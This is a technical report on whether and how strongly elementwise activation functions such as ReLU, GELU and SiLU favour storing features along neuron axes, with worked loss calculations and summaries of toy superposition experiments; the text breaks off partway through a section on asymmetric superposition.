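# Why elementwise activation functions such as ReLU and GELU favour storing features along neuron axes, and how strongly

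## What it means for an activation function to favour the neuron axes

An artificial neural network transforms a list of numbers by alternating linear and nonlinear steps. Each linear step multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts. Each nonlinear step applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. Without the nonlinear steps, the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, so extra layers would add nothing. Most networks use an elementwise activation function, which applies the same scalar rule to each number in the list separately.

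An elementwise activation function acts on each coordinate of a layer separately, so the coordinate axes differ from other directions even before training. This matters in practice to researchers who try to work out what a network represents. They can study the coordinates one by one if each property of the input has its own, but if the properties lie along other directions, they have to find those directions first. Whether an elementwise function pushes properties onto the axes, and how strongly, depends on the function, the task and the size of the function's inputs.

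### The parts of a hidden layer

Take an input vector x with n entries. A hidden layer, so called because it lies between input and output, computes

h = f(Wx),

where W is a matrix with m rows and f acts on each entry of Wx in turn. Each of the m coordinates is a neuron. A neuron's pre-activation is its entry of Wx, a weighted sum of the inputs that uses the weights in that neuron's row of W. With weights (2, −1) and input (3, 5), for instance, the pre-activation is 2·3 − 1·5 = 1. A second matrix A, the readout, maps the hidden layer to the output, y = Ah. Some small models use a tied readout, which means that A is simply the transpose of W. Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each pre-activation.

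A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. Here it is a scalar that measures how strongly the property is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies small networks in which the entries of x are themselves the features, so column i of W is the direction that feature i occupies in the hidden layer. Axis-aligned storage gives each feature one neuron, so its column has a single nonzero entry. Rotated storage keeps the columns at right angles but lets each have nonzero entries for several neurons. A neuron that carries one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that carries several is polysemantic.

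Sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. In Elhage and colleagues' synthetic data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. High sparsity allows superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so features interfere. For example, if three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, activating one at strength 1 produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the others. The network can tolerate this interference if features are rarely active together.

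Superposition and rotated storage both produce polysemantic neurons, but only superposition requires more features than neurons. For example, two features stored in two neurons, along directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each use both neurons. This case is a cleaner test of the activation function than superposition, because each feature could have its own neuron.

### A linear layer can rotate freely

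Remove the activation function, so that h = Wx and y = AWx. Now choose any orthogonal matrix O, which is to say a rotation or a reflection, whose transpose Oᵀ undoes it. Replace W by OW and A by AOᵀ. The output becomes

AOᵀOWx = AWx,

the same as before for every input. The hidden vectors have all turned, each neuron now carries a different mixture, and nothing outside the layer has changed. A tied readout adjusts by itself, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, as Elhage and colleagues point out for their own linear hidden layer.

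*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of weight changes that preserve a network's outputs, shows that the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the readout weights are multiplied by its inverse. The hidden space can therefore be stretched and sheared as well as rotated. So if a feature lies along one neuron's axis in a purely linear layer, the function the network computes cannot be the reason.

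### What ReLU does to a rotated vector

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A direct calculation shows that it breaks the freedom to rotate.

Suppose two features are stored on two neurons, one on each, and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. The pre-activations are (1, 0), and ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the feature directions are instead rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the same feature gives pre-activations (0.707, −0.707). ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, leaving (0.707, 0). Rotating back by 45 degrees gives (0.5, 0.5), so both features are read out at half strength when the correct values are (1, 0). The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

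A better readout cannot, in general, repair this. If both features are present at strength 0.5, the pre-activations under the same clockwise rotation are (0.707, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The first feature alone at strength 1 produces the same hidden vector, so no readout, linear or not, can tell the two inputs apart. With axis-aligned storage, the hidden vectors would have been (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0).

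However, a rotation doesn't damage every input equally. When the second feature is active alone, the clockwise rotation moves it to (0.707, 0.707). Both entries are positive, so the feature comes back intact. The amount of damage therefore depends on which inputs occur and how often, and one example isn't enough to measure it.

ReLU lacks rotation equivariance. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, writes this property as f(Rx) = R f(x) for every orthogonal matrix R, which means that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. Isotropic functions, which change a vector's length but not its direction, are rotation equivariant.

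Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tested the practical consequence on a five-layer image classifier. They trained it, transformed the weights just before one of its ReLU layers, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. After a random permutation of the channels combined with positive rescaling, the retrained network lost little accuracy. After a random rotation it lost significantly more, because no matrix in the later layers could undo the change. The experiment confirms that ReLU obstructs rotation in a working network. It doesn't show where features lay before the rotation, because rotating any set of useful directions before a fixed ReLU would reduce accuracy, whether or not those directions lay along neuron axes.

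### Which changes of basis survive

Some changes to the neurons leave the network's output the same. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, has no effect because the same f applies to every neuron. ReLU also allows positive rescaling. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels that. With an odd function such as tanh, for which f(−z) = −f(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together also has no effect.

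Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, prove that the list is nearly complete. For continuous elementwise functions whose graph is not a straight line, they find only these cases and two more exotic ones, in which the function repeats its shape at fixed multiples of scale. Some individual rotations are allowed, such as a quarter turn under tanh, which swaps two axes and flips one sign, but the full continuous family of rotations never is. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, have the least freedom. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that for these functions f(αz) = αf(z) holds for all z only when α = 1, and they are not odd either.

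| Activation function | Property | Changes of basis that leave outputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| none (linear layer) | f(z) = z | any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | f(αz) = αf(z) for α > 0 | permutations, positive rescaling |
| tanh | f(−z) = −f(z) | permutations, sign flips |
| GELU, SiLU | neither | permutations |

The surviving changes all map axes to axes. For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues prove that the permissible matrices are exactly those that map the set of positive neuron axes to itself, and that any finite set of rays that all those matrices preserve must lie along the axes. One can therefore recover the axes from the function alone, without looking at data or weights. This makes the axes a "privileged basis", meaning a set of directions that the architecture treats differently from others, whether or not any feature lies along them.

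### The shapes of ReLU, GELU and SiLU

The Gaussian error linear unit is GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The sigmoid linear unit is SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both multiply the input by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. The values in the table follow from these formulas.

| z | −2 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
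| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| GELU | −0.046 | −0.159 | −0.046 | 0.054 | 0.841 | 1.954 |
| SiLU | −0.238 | −0.269 | −0.048 | 0.052 | 0.731 | 1.762 |

ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet in a kink at zero. GELU and SiLU are smooth. As z increases from large negative values, each function falls from just below zero to a shallow minimum (about −0.17 near z = −0.75 for GELU, about −0.28 near z = −1.28 for SiLU), then rises through zero with slope 1/2 and approaches the line f(z) = z. SiLU bends more gradually. Both are close to ReLU when |z| is large and to the line z/2 when z is near zero.

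ReLU, GELU and SiLU each split into a linear part and an even part, one that gives the same value for z and −z. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) classifies activation functions by whether they split this way. ReLU is z/2 + |z|/2. The formulas for GELU and SiLU can be rewritten as z/2 + z(Φ(z) − ½) and z/2 + (z/2)tanh(z/2). The linear part commutes with every rotation, so only the even part can make one storage direction better than another.

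In the 45-degree example, the rotated pre-activations (0.707, −0.707) give a linear half of (0.354, −0.354), which rotates back to (0.5, 0), the same as with aligned storage. The even half is (0.354, 0.354), which rotates back to (0, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0). The error therefore comes entirely from the even half ending up on the wrong feature.

The split also allows a few changes beyond those the table lists as surviving. Flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights changes only its linear term, so the network computes the same function if other neurons make up the difference. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a tent-shaped function that three ReLU neurons can build with incoming weights that are either all positive or all negative. They also show that a layer with spare neurons can hold duplicates, or extra neurons whose contributions cancel in the readout. So even with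 ReLU, the function a network computes doesn't fully determine its hidden activity.

### Distinguishing the axes and favouring them

ReLU treats the neuron axes differently from other directions, but this alone doesn't show that ReLU networks put features on neurons. That inference combines three claims, and some can be true while others are false.

The weakest is that the function distinguishes the axes. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU the algebra above settles this completely.

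A stronger claim is that axis-aligned storage gives lower loss, the error that training tries to reduce. This is what it means for an activation function to favour the axes, and it always depends on the task and the distribution of inputs. The strength of the preference is the loss of the best network with rotated storage minus the loss of the best network with aligned storage. This difference can be zero. In the 45-degree example, adding a bias of 1 to both neurons makes the rotated pre-activations (1.707, 0.293). ReLU leaves these unchanged, so a readout that subtracts the 1 and rotates back returns (1, 0) exactly. The same holds whenever both features lie between 0 and 1, since no rotated pre-activation is then below −0.707 before the bias is added. ReLU still treats the axes differently from other directions, but rotated storage doesn't increase the loss, and Elhage and colleagues saw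 trained toy networks use a bias in this way. The difference can also be negative. If the task is to output max(0, x₁ − x₂) for nonnegative features, one neuron with weights (1, −1) does it perfectly, while a layer that stores x₁ and x₂ on separate neurons, with a linear readout, cannot.

The strongest claim is that training finds axis-aligned storage. If aligned storage has lower loss, training is more likely to find it, but this isn't guaranteed, because training follows the local gradient and can stop at a solution that is good enough. Aligned features in a trained network also wouldn't prove that the activation function caused the alignment. Bird observes that initialisation schemes, normalisers and optimisers are typically elementwise too, and any of these might favour the same axes.

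Elhage and colleagues write that "having a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned". They treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition, without which it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable.

The first step is to calculate how much the loss increases when the features are rotated away from the neuron axes. For a two-neuron ReLU layer, this increase can be calculated exactly once the distribution of the features and the form of the readout are fixed. The second step is to check whether the network can do its task with its neurons on a straight stretch of the activation function, since the increase then disappears, as the bias example showed. For GELU and SiLU, one also needs the input scale s, the standard deviation of a neuron's pre-activations, because these functions are nearly linear for small inputs and strongly bent for larger ones.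 ReLU has no such dependence because it has the same shape at every scale. Intervention makes sense only after these steps, and it consists of changing the activation function or rotating the basis in which it acts, training again, and checking whether the features move with it.

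## Calculating the cost of rotated storage in a two-neuron ReLU layer

In the 45-degree example, one input lost half of its squared length and another lost nothing, so the average loss from rotated storage depends on how often each kind of input occurs. The calculation below gives the exact average for two features and two neurons. It is this report's own, except where a source is cited.

Take two independent features, x₁ and x₂, from the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues. Each is present with probability p, which is one minus the sparsity, and is then uniform between 0 and 1. The layer computes h = ReLU(Rx), where R turns the features clockwise by an angle t, so the two pre-activations are

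z₁ = x₁ cos t + x₂ sin t
z₂ = x₂ cos t − x₁ sin t.

The readout is tied, so it rotates the hidden vector back: y = Rᵀh. The calculation only needs to cover angles up to 45 degrees, because a feature direction that tilts further from one neuron's axis is closer to the other's. Swapping the neurons, and changing a sign where necessary, then gives a smaller tilt and a lower loss.

### The loss with a tied readout

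A rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so the error is the same before and after rotating back:

‖x − Rᵀ ReLU(Rx)‖² = ‖Rx − ReLU(Rx)‖².

The right-hand side is the squared length of the negative part of Rx. The first pre-activation is never negative. The second is negative when x₂ is less than x₁ tan t, and the error is then (x₁ sin t − x₂ cos t)².

If only x₁ is present, which happens with probability p(1−p), the error is x₁² sin²t. The average of x₁² over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so this case contributes p(1−p) sin²t / 3. If only x₂ is present, there is no error.

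Both features are present with probability p². For a fixed x₁, integrating the squared error over x₂ from 0 to x₁ tan t gives x₁³ sin³t / (3 cos t). The average of x₁³ is 1/4, so this case contributes p² sin³t / (12 cos t). The total is

L(t) = p(1−p) sin²t / 3 + p² sin³t / (12 cos t).

The average squared length of the input is 2p/3. Dividing the loss by this gives the share of the input that the layer loses.

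| Angle t | Loss at p = 0.1 | Share lost, p = 0.01 | Share lost, p = 0.1 | Share lost, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.0009 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 20° | 0.0035 | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 30° | 0.0076 | 12.4% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| 45° | 0.0154 | 24.8% | 23.1% | 6.3% |

Aligned storage is therefore best under these assumptions, and at p = 0.1 a full 45-degree rotation loses 0.0154 out of 0.0667, or 23%. For small angles the loss grows with the square of the angle, so a layer rotated by 10 degrees loses less than a fifteenth of what it loses at 45 degrees.

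Scaling the tied readout up or down doesn't help. Since z·ReLU(z) = ReLU(z)² for every z, the best common scale is 1.

In this layer, sparsity increases the loss from rotation. When x₁ is active alone, nothing offsets its negative contribution to the second neuron, but when x₂ is also active, it raises that neuron's pre-activation and often keeps it above zero. If the features are always present (p = 1), the first term of the formula disappears and the loss for small angles grows only with the cube of the angle.

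### Why the features need to be nonnegative and to reach zero

This loss appeared before the study of superposition, in work on blind source separation, the task of recovering independent signals from recordings that mix them, without knowing how they were mixed. Yuan (2009), in *Advances in Independent Component Analysis and Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describes a cost function that Plumbley proposed for nonnegative signals: rotate the data, replace negative entries with zero, rotate back and measure the squared error. Yuan reduces it to the sum of the squared negative entries, as above.

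Plumbley also proved when this loss can be zero. Suppose the signals are independent and nonnegative, with unit variance. Suppose too that they are "well-grounded", which *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) defines as having a positive probability of falling below any positive threshold. Then an orthogonal transformation keeps them nonnegative only if it is a permutation. With a tied readout and no bias, a layer of any size therefore has zero loss only if each such feature has its own neuron.

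The condition on small values matters. If both features always took values between 0.5 and 1, the second pre-activation would stay nonnegative as long as tan t was no more than 0.5, so the layer could rotate by up to 26 degrees without the ReLU clipping anything. This isn't possible when the features are often exactly zero.

Sparsity, by contrast, isn't necessary. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) considers an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, for data in which a square orthogonal matrix mixes nonnegative features. The squared loss has a global minimum where the encoder undoes the mixing, whether or not the features are sparse. In the two-neuron formula, too, the loss is positive for any t above zero even at p = 1, although sparsity changes the size of the penalty.

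In the two-neuron case, training also finds aligned storage if only the angle can change, because L(t) increases all the way from 0 to 45 degrees and gradient descent therefore reduces the angle. For more neurons, *A "nonnegative PCA" algorithm for independent component analysis* (2004) proposed a learning rule based on the rectifier (another name for ReLU) and conjectured that it would recover well-grounded nonnegative signals under reasonable starting conditions. *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search* (Oja and Plumbley, 2004) proved global convergence for a gradient method that minimises the cost over orthogonal matrices. The restriction to orthogonal matrices matters a good deal, because ordinary training can also change the readout separately and add biases.

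### An untied readout removes most of the cost

Now let the readout be any linear map, while the input map remains a 45-degree rotation. The first feature alone, at strength a, produces the hidden vector (0.707a, 0). The second alone produces (0.707a, 0.707a). These vectors lie along different lines, so one linear readout can decode both exactly:

y₁ = √2 (h₁ − h₂)
y₂ = √2 h₂.

Errors remain only when both features are present. If x₂ is larger, this readout returns (2x₁, x₂ − x₁), and if x₁ is larger, it returns (x₁ + x₂, 0). In both cases, each output is wrong by the value of the smaller feature, so the total squared error is twice the square of that value. The smaller of two independent uniform variables has a mean square of 1/6, so the average squared error is 1/3 when both features are present and p²/3 overall.

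At p = 0.1 this is 0.0033, or 5% of the input, compared with 0.0154 for the tied readout. It is an upper bound, because a readout fitted to the whole distribution could allow small errors on single features to reduce the errors on pairs. The error can't reach zero, since ReLU still maps some different inputs to the same hidden vector.

With a tied readout, the share lost at 45 degrees rises towards 25% as features become rarer, whereas with an untied readout it is at most p/2, which goes to zero. At p = 0.01, the loss is 24.8% with a tied readout and at most 0.5% with an untied one. Most of the penalty for rotating sparse features therefore comes from requiring the readout to be the transpose of the input map, which ReLU does not require. Many real layers have separate input and output weights, so the tied figure probably overstates how strongly ReLU favours neuron axes in them.

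### A bias can remove all of it

In the earlier 45-degree example, a bias of 1 on both neurons removed the penalty for rotation. Only the second neuron needs a bias, and it can be smaller. The lowest value of z₂ is −sin t, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the smallest sufficient bias is sin t, which is 0.17 at 10 degrees and 0.71 at 45 degrees. With this bias, rotation has no penalty for any p, even with a tied readout.

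A bias b smaller than sin t also reduces the average error when only x₁ is present, from sin²t / 3 to (sin t − b)³ / (3 sin t). Setting b to (sin t) / 2 removes seven eighths of this error.

A finite bias can remove the error completely only if feature values have an upper limit. The uniform distribution used by Elhage and colleagues has one, but they call that choice arbitrary and say that an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, would also be natural. For a feature with an exponential distribution of mean 1, active alone, the error is 2 sin²t · exp(−b / sin t). Raising the bias by sin t divides this error by about 2.7, but no finite bias removes it. A bias also keeps neurons active when no feature is present, which matters if activity itself is penalised.

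Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, reached a related conclusion for autoencoders with a narrow hidden layer. Their inputs had zero mean and consisted of a few strong directions plus Gaussian noise. To reconstruct these inputs, ReLU autoencoders needed trainable biases, while autoencoders with S-shaped activation functions needed a readout separate from the input weights. The tied, bias-free calculation rules out both of these freedoms.

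### Features that are symmetric about zero

Suppose next that x and −x are equally likely, so that a feature is as likely to be −0.6 as 0.6. Then Rx and −Rx are also equally likely, and the positive and negative parts of Rx have the same average squared length. ReLU removes the negative part. With a tied readout and no bias, the layer therefore loses exactly half of the input's average squared length at every angle, including zero. ReLU still treats the axes differently from other directions, but the loss gives no reason to store features along them.

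This tie depends on the readout. With an untied readout, sparse symmetric features actually do better when rotated. To see why, assume that features are so rare that inputs containing both of them can be ignored. Aligned storage loses every negative value, which is half of the squared length. After a 45-degree rotation, the four possible signals produce these hidden vectors, up to a common scale:

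| Active feature | Hidden vector | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ positive | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ negative | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| x₂ positive | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| x₂ negative | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

Only the last signal disappears. A linear readout can't recover the other three exactly, because the third hidden vector is the sum of the first two, while the first two correct outputs add up to zero. The least-squares readout returns (1, 1/3), (−1, 1/3) and (0, 2/3). Each is off by 1/3, so their squared errors add up to 1/3. Adding the error of 1 for the lost signal gives 4/3 out of a total squared length of 4, so the layer loses one third of the squared length, compared with one half for aligned storage. Repeating the calculation for other angles shows that 45 degrees is the best rotation. ReLU can therefore favour rotated storage when features are signed, even though it favours aligned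 storage when they are nonnegative.

Changing the elementwise function can also reverse the preference. In *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) analysed autoencoders that use the sign function, which outputs only +1 or −1, as their activation. They compared a random rotation with aligned storage for independent features of mean zero and variance one. In a large layer with as many neurons as features, the rotation leaves an error of 1 − 2/π, about 0.36 per feature, whatever the features' distribution. Aligned storage leaves an error of 1 − (E|x|)², where E|x| is the average absolute value of a feature, so it has the lower error only if E|x| exceeds √(2/π), about 0.80.

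Consider features that are zero with probability 1−p and otherwise equal to plus or minus 1/√p, with both signs equally likely. Here E|x| = √p, so by the criterion of Kögler and colleagues, aligned storage wins only if p is above 2/π, or about 0.64. Sparser features favour the rotation because the output of an aligned neuron, if limited to +1 or −1, can't indicate that its feature is absent, whereas a rotated neuron responds to many features at once, and these are rarely all absent. Kögler and colleagues observed in simulations that gradient descent also switches between rotated and aligned solutions as p changes. Elementwise activation functions therefore don't always favour the axes, even for tasks that only involve reproducing the features.

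### Gaussian features and the need for structure in the data

If the two features are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and equal variance, no choice of readout or bias creates a preference for any storage angle. Their joint distribution is unchanged by rotation, so the pre-activations Rx have the same distribution at every angle. The readout RᵀA therefore achieves with rotated storage any result that A achieves with aligned storage. This holds for every activation function, elementwise or not.

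The symmetric and Gaussian examples fail to favour the neuron axes for different reasons. Sparse symmetric features have special directions, but the negative part of a tied ReLU layer doesn't distinguish them from other directions. Gaussian features of equal variance have no special directions. A preference for the neuron axes requires special directions in both the data and the activation function, and a loss that depends on whether the two line up.

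Researchers in source separation reached this requirement long ago through principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. A linear autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer is closely related to PCA. According to *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023), Bourlard and Kamp in 1988 and Baldi and Hornik in 1989 showed that such a network finds the subspace that the leading principal components span, but not the components themselves, because any rotation within the subspace gives the same loss. PCA can choose axes by ranking them by variance, but this fails when two components vary equally.

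Independent component analysis (ICA) uses more of the data's structure by looking for directions along which the signals are statistically independent, not merely uncorrelated. Kanavati and colleagues illustrate the difference with a square and a circle. Two independent uniform variables of equal variance fill a square, whose sides can be identified using independence but not variance alone. Two Gaussian variables fill a circle, which has no sides to find. In 1994, Comon showed that independent signals can be recovered, up to order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

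An autoencoder can carry out this search if it has an elementwise nonlinearity. In the version that Karhunen and Joutsensalo introduced in 1994, called nonlinear PCA, one first whitens the data, which means transforming them so that all components are uncorrelated and have variance one. One then minimises

E‖x − Wᵀ f(Wx)‖²

over orthogonal matrices W. Since W preserves length, this equals the average of ‖z − f(z)‖², with z = Wx. Choosing ReLU for f gives the two-neuron loss calculated above. For suitable non-Gaussian signals, the nonlinearity reduces the remaining freedom from any rotation to a reordering of the components, possibly with sign changes. With nonnegative signals and ReLU, as Yuan notes, the sign ambiguity disappears as well.

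Kanavati and colleagues demonstrated the difference on three artificial signals, a sine wave, a square wave and a sawtooth, after mixing them with an orthogonal matrix. The square wave and the sawtooth had the same variance. Linear PCA recovered the sine wave but left the other two mixed, while their form of nonlinear PCA separated all three.

Whether the components can be separated depends on the shape of the activation function as well as the data. For that experiment, Kanavati and colleagues used f(z) = a tanh(z/a) with a = 0.8. They also tested small patches of natural images, whose components tend to take extreme values more often than Gaussian variables do. There, the components were separated with a = 4 but not with a = 1. A small a squashes large values too strongly, but a very large a makes the function nearly linear over the range of the data, so the components can again be rotated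 freely.

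## Training toy superposition models with a ReLU hidden layer

The two-neuron layer had as many neurons as features, so every feature could have a neuron to itself. The argument that activation functions align features with neurons comes largely from experiments that Elhage and colleagues ran in 2022 with fewer neurons than features. The results depend on what the network has to compute and on which layer contains the activation function.

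### From a linear hidden layer to a ReLU hidden layer

Their basic model compresses the features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Only the output has an activation function. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by a fixed number called its importance. When features are dense, the model stores as many as the hidden layer has dimensions and ignores the rest. As features become sparser, it stores more of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions and later in shapes such as a pentagon, which fits five features into two dimensions.

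Two features stored in opposite directions show how the output ReLU helps. Suppose the hidden layer has one dimension, with x₁ stored at +1 and x₂ at −1. If x₁ is active alone at strength 1, the readings are (1, −1), and the output ReLU changes the −1 to 0. When either feature is active alone, the model therefore recovers it exactly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares decoders for this case. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each.

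Because the hidden layer is linear, the neuron axes play no part in this model, and a pentagon works equally well at any angle.

Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

One neuron can no longer store an opposite pair of features, because x₂ alone gives a negative pre-activation, which the hidden ReLU sets to zero. W also can no longer be rotated freely, so its entries show directly which features each neuron carries.

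### Reconstructing ten features with five neurons

The main experiment used 10 features and 5 neurons, with no hidden bias. Feature i had importance 0.75^i. Such small models were hard to optimise, so Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 for each setting shown and kept the one with the lowest loss. The table gives their results by p, the probability that a feature is present. The totals in the last column follow from the arrangements.

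| p | Arrangement in the best model | Features represented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | five neurons with one feature each | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | three neurons with one feature each, two sharing three features | 6 |
| 0.15 | two neurons with one feature each, three sharing five features | 7 |
| 0.12 | one neuron with one feature, four sharing six features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | five neurons sharing eight features | 8 |
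| 0.04 and below | a pair of neurons for each feature | 10 |

Sparser features thus lead to fewer monosemantic neurons, but the polysemantic neurons still form an orderly code. When two neurons share three features, the feature directions are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The hidden ReLU turns these into (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each feature activates a different set of neurons. At p = 0.12, one of the shared neurons separates important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature uses two of the other three shared neurons, and each unimportant feature uses one. The code at p = 0.15 has no such simple description. The sparsest features each have their own pair of neurons, out of the exactly ten pairs that five neurons can form.

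### Why shared neurons can beat dedicated ones

If each neuron stores one feature, the hidden layer leaves out five of the ten features. The network makes an error whenever one of those five occurs, so the resulting loss is proportional to p when p is small. Sharing neurons causes errors mainly when two features occur together, which has a probability proportional to p². The following calculation, which is not in the paper, compares the two losses for the ten-feature model.

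A model with five hidden neurons can represent ten features, one for each pair of neurons, if each feature has a weight of 0.707 on its own pair and −0.707 on the other three neurons. When the feature on neurons 1 and 2 is active alone at strength 1, the hidden vector after the ReLU is (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0, 0). Applying the same weights to this vector gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for that feature, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the feature on neurons 1 and 3, and −1 for the feature on neurons 3 and 4, which the output ReLU changes to 0. The model recovers each of the ten features exactly when it is active alone.

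Now suppose two features are active, at strengths a and b, with b the smaller. Exactly two of the ten outputs are then wrong, each by b:

- If the features have no neuron in common, they read a − b and 0 when they should read a and b.
- If they have one neuron in common, both read correctly, but the two inactive features that pair this neuron with an unused one read b when they should read 0.

The average of b² is 1/6. If we ignore inputs with three or more active features, summing over all 45 pairs of features gives a loss of about 1.5p² times the total importance.

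If each neuron stores one feature, the five missing features account for 19% of the total importance, and each has a mean square of p/3. The loss is therefore about 0.064p times the total importance. The pair code has the same loss at p = 0.043 and a lower loss below that. If all features were equally important, the missing ones would account for half the total importance, and the pair code would have the lower loss below p = 0.11.

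The best trained models used the pair code at p = 0.04 and below, close to the calculated 0.043. This agreement is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the intermediate codes that the trained models had already moved to at higher p. The calculation still shows why a network can stop using dedicated neurons even though ReLU penalises rotation. Dedicated neurons avoid interference, but if there are too few, some features are lost.

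### Why reconstruction is a weak test of the hidden ReLU

Elhage and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own experiment. Reproducing the input doesn't require a hidden ReLU, so the ReLU only restricts how the network can encode features. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes them all positive, which removes the penalty for rotation as it did in the two-neuron layer.

Leaving out the hidden bias doesn't fully prevent this, because a network with enough features can simulate a bias by averaging over many of them. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on each of 100 features. If all are present, with values uniform between 0 and 1, their sum has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of only 2.9, so it acts almost like a constant. If each is present with probability p = 0.01, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.58, so the sum is far too variable to replace a bias.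 Simulating a bias therefore works best with many dense features, which is one reason the experiment used only five neurons.

In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Hobbhahn independently replicated the results for the ReLU hidden layer. Hobbhahn also trained a more standard network, with separate input and output weights and a bias on each layer. Some hidden values were negative before the bias was added, but the biases were always positive and moved the hidden vectors towards the quadrant where both coordinates are positive.

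### Computing absolute values

To make the hidden ReLU necessary, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output |x| for each feature. Features that were present now took values between −1 and 1, and the input and output weights were separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x)
y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −0.6, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.6. When trained on 3 features with 6 neurons, the network learned this solution, with one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values.

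This task penalises rotation even when features are sparse and the readout is free, whereas those two conditions removed most of the penalty for reconstruction. A calculation for two features and four neurons shows why. Aligned neurons have the input weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives, up to scale, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each feature alone then produces these hidden vectors:

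| Input | Hidden vector after rotation | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ = −1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ = 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| x₂ = −1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The two hidden vectors for x₁ add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the two for x₂. Any linear readout for |x₁| must therefore give the same total over the first two rows as over the last two, but the correct totals are 2 and 0. The best linear readout returns 0.5 for both outputs every time, which loses half of the squared length, whereas aligned neurons have no loss. Adding the output ReLU without a bias doesn't reduce the readout's loss.

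The larger experiment used 40 neurons and 100 features, with feature i given importance 0.8^i. Each feature needs two neurons if none are shared, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. The 20 most important features hold 98.8% of the total importance, so the network has much less to gain from sharing neurons than in the reconstruction experiment, where the five missing features held 19%.

All neurons were monosemantic at p = 1 and p = 0.3. A few became slightly polysemantic at p = 0.1. At p = 0.03, a small number of highly polysemantic neurons carried features of low importance, and by p = 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate values of p, the most important features tended to keep their own neurons.

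Many neurons in the mixed regimes had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would overestimate how well the features align with neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have seen the same pattern in language models, but consider the resemblance only suggestive. They graded by eye how polysemantic each neuron was, so the experiment shows when alignment appears but doesn't measure how strong it is.

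### Asymmetric superposition

Some of the shared neurons in the absolute-value network had unequal weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has input weights of 2 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂, and output weights of 1/2 for y₁ and 2 for y₂.

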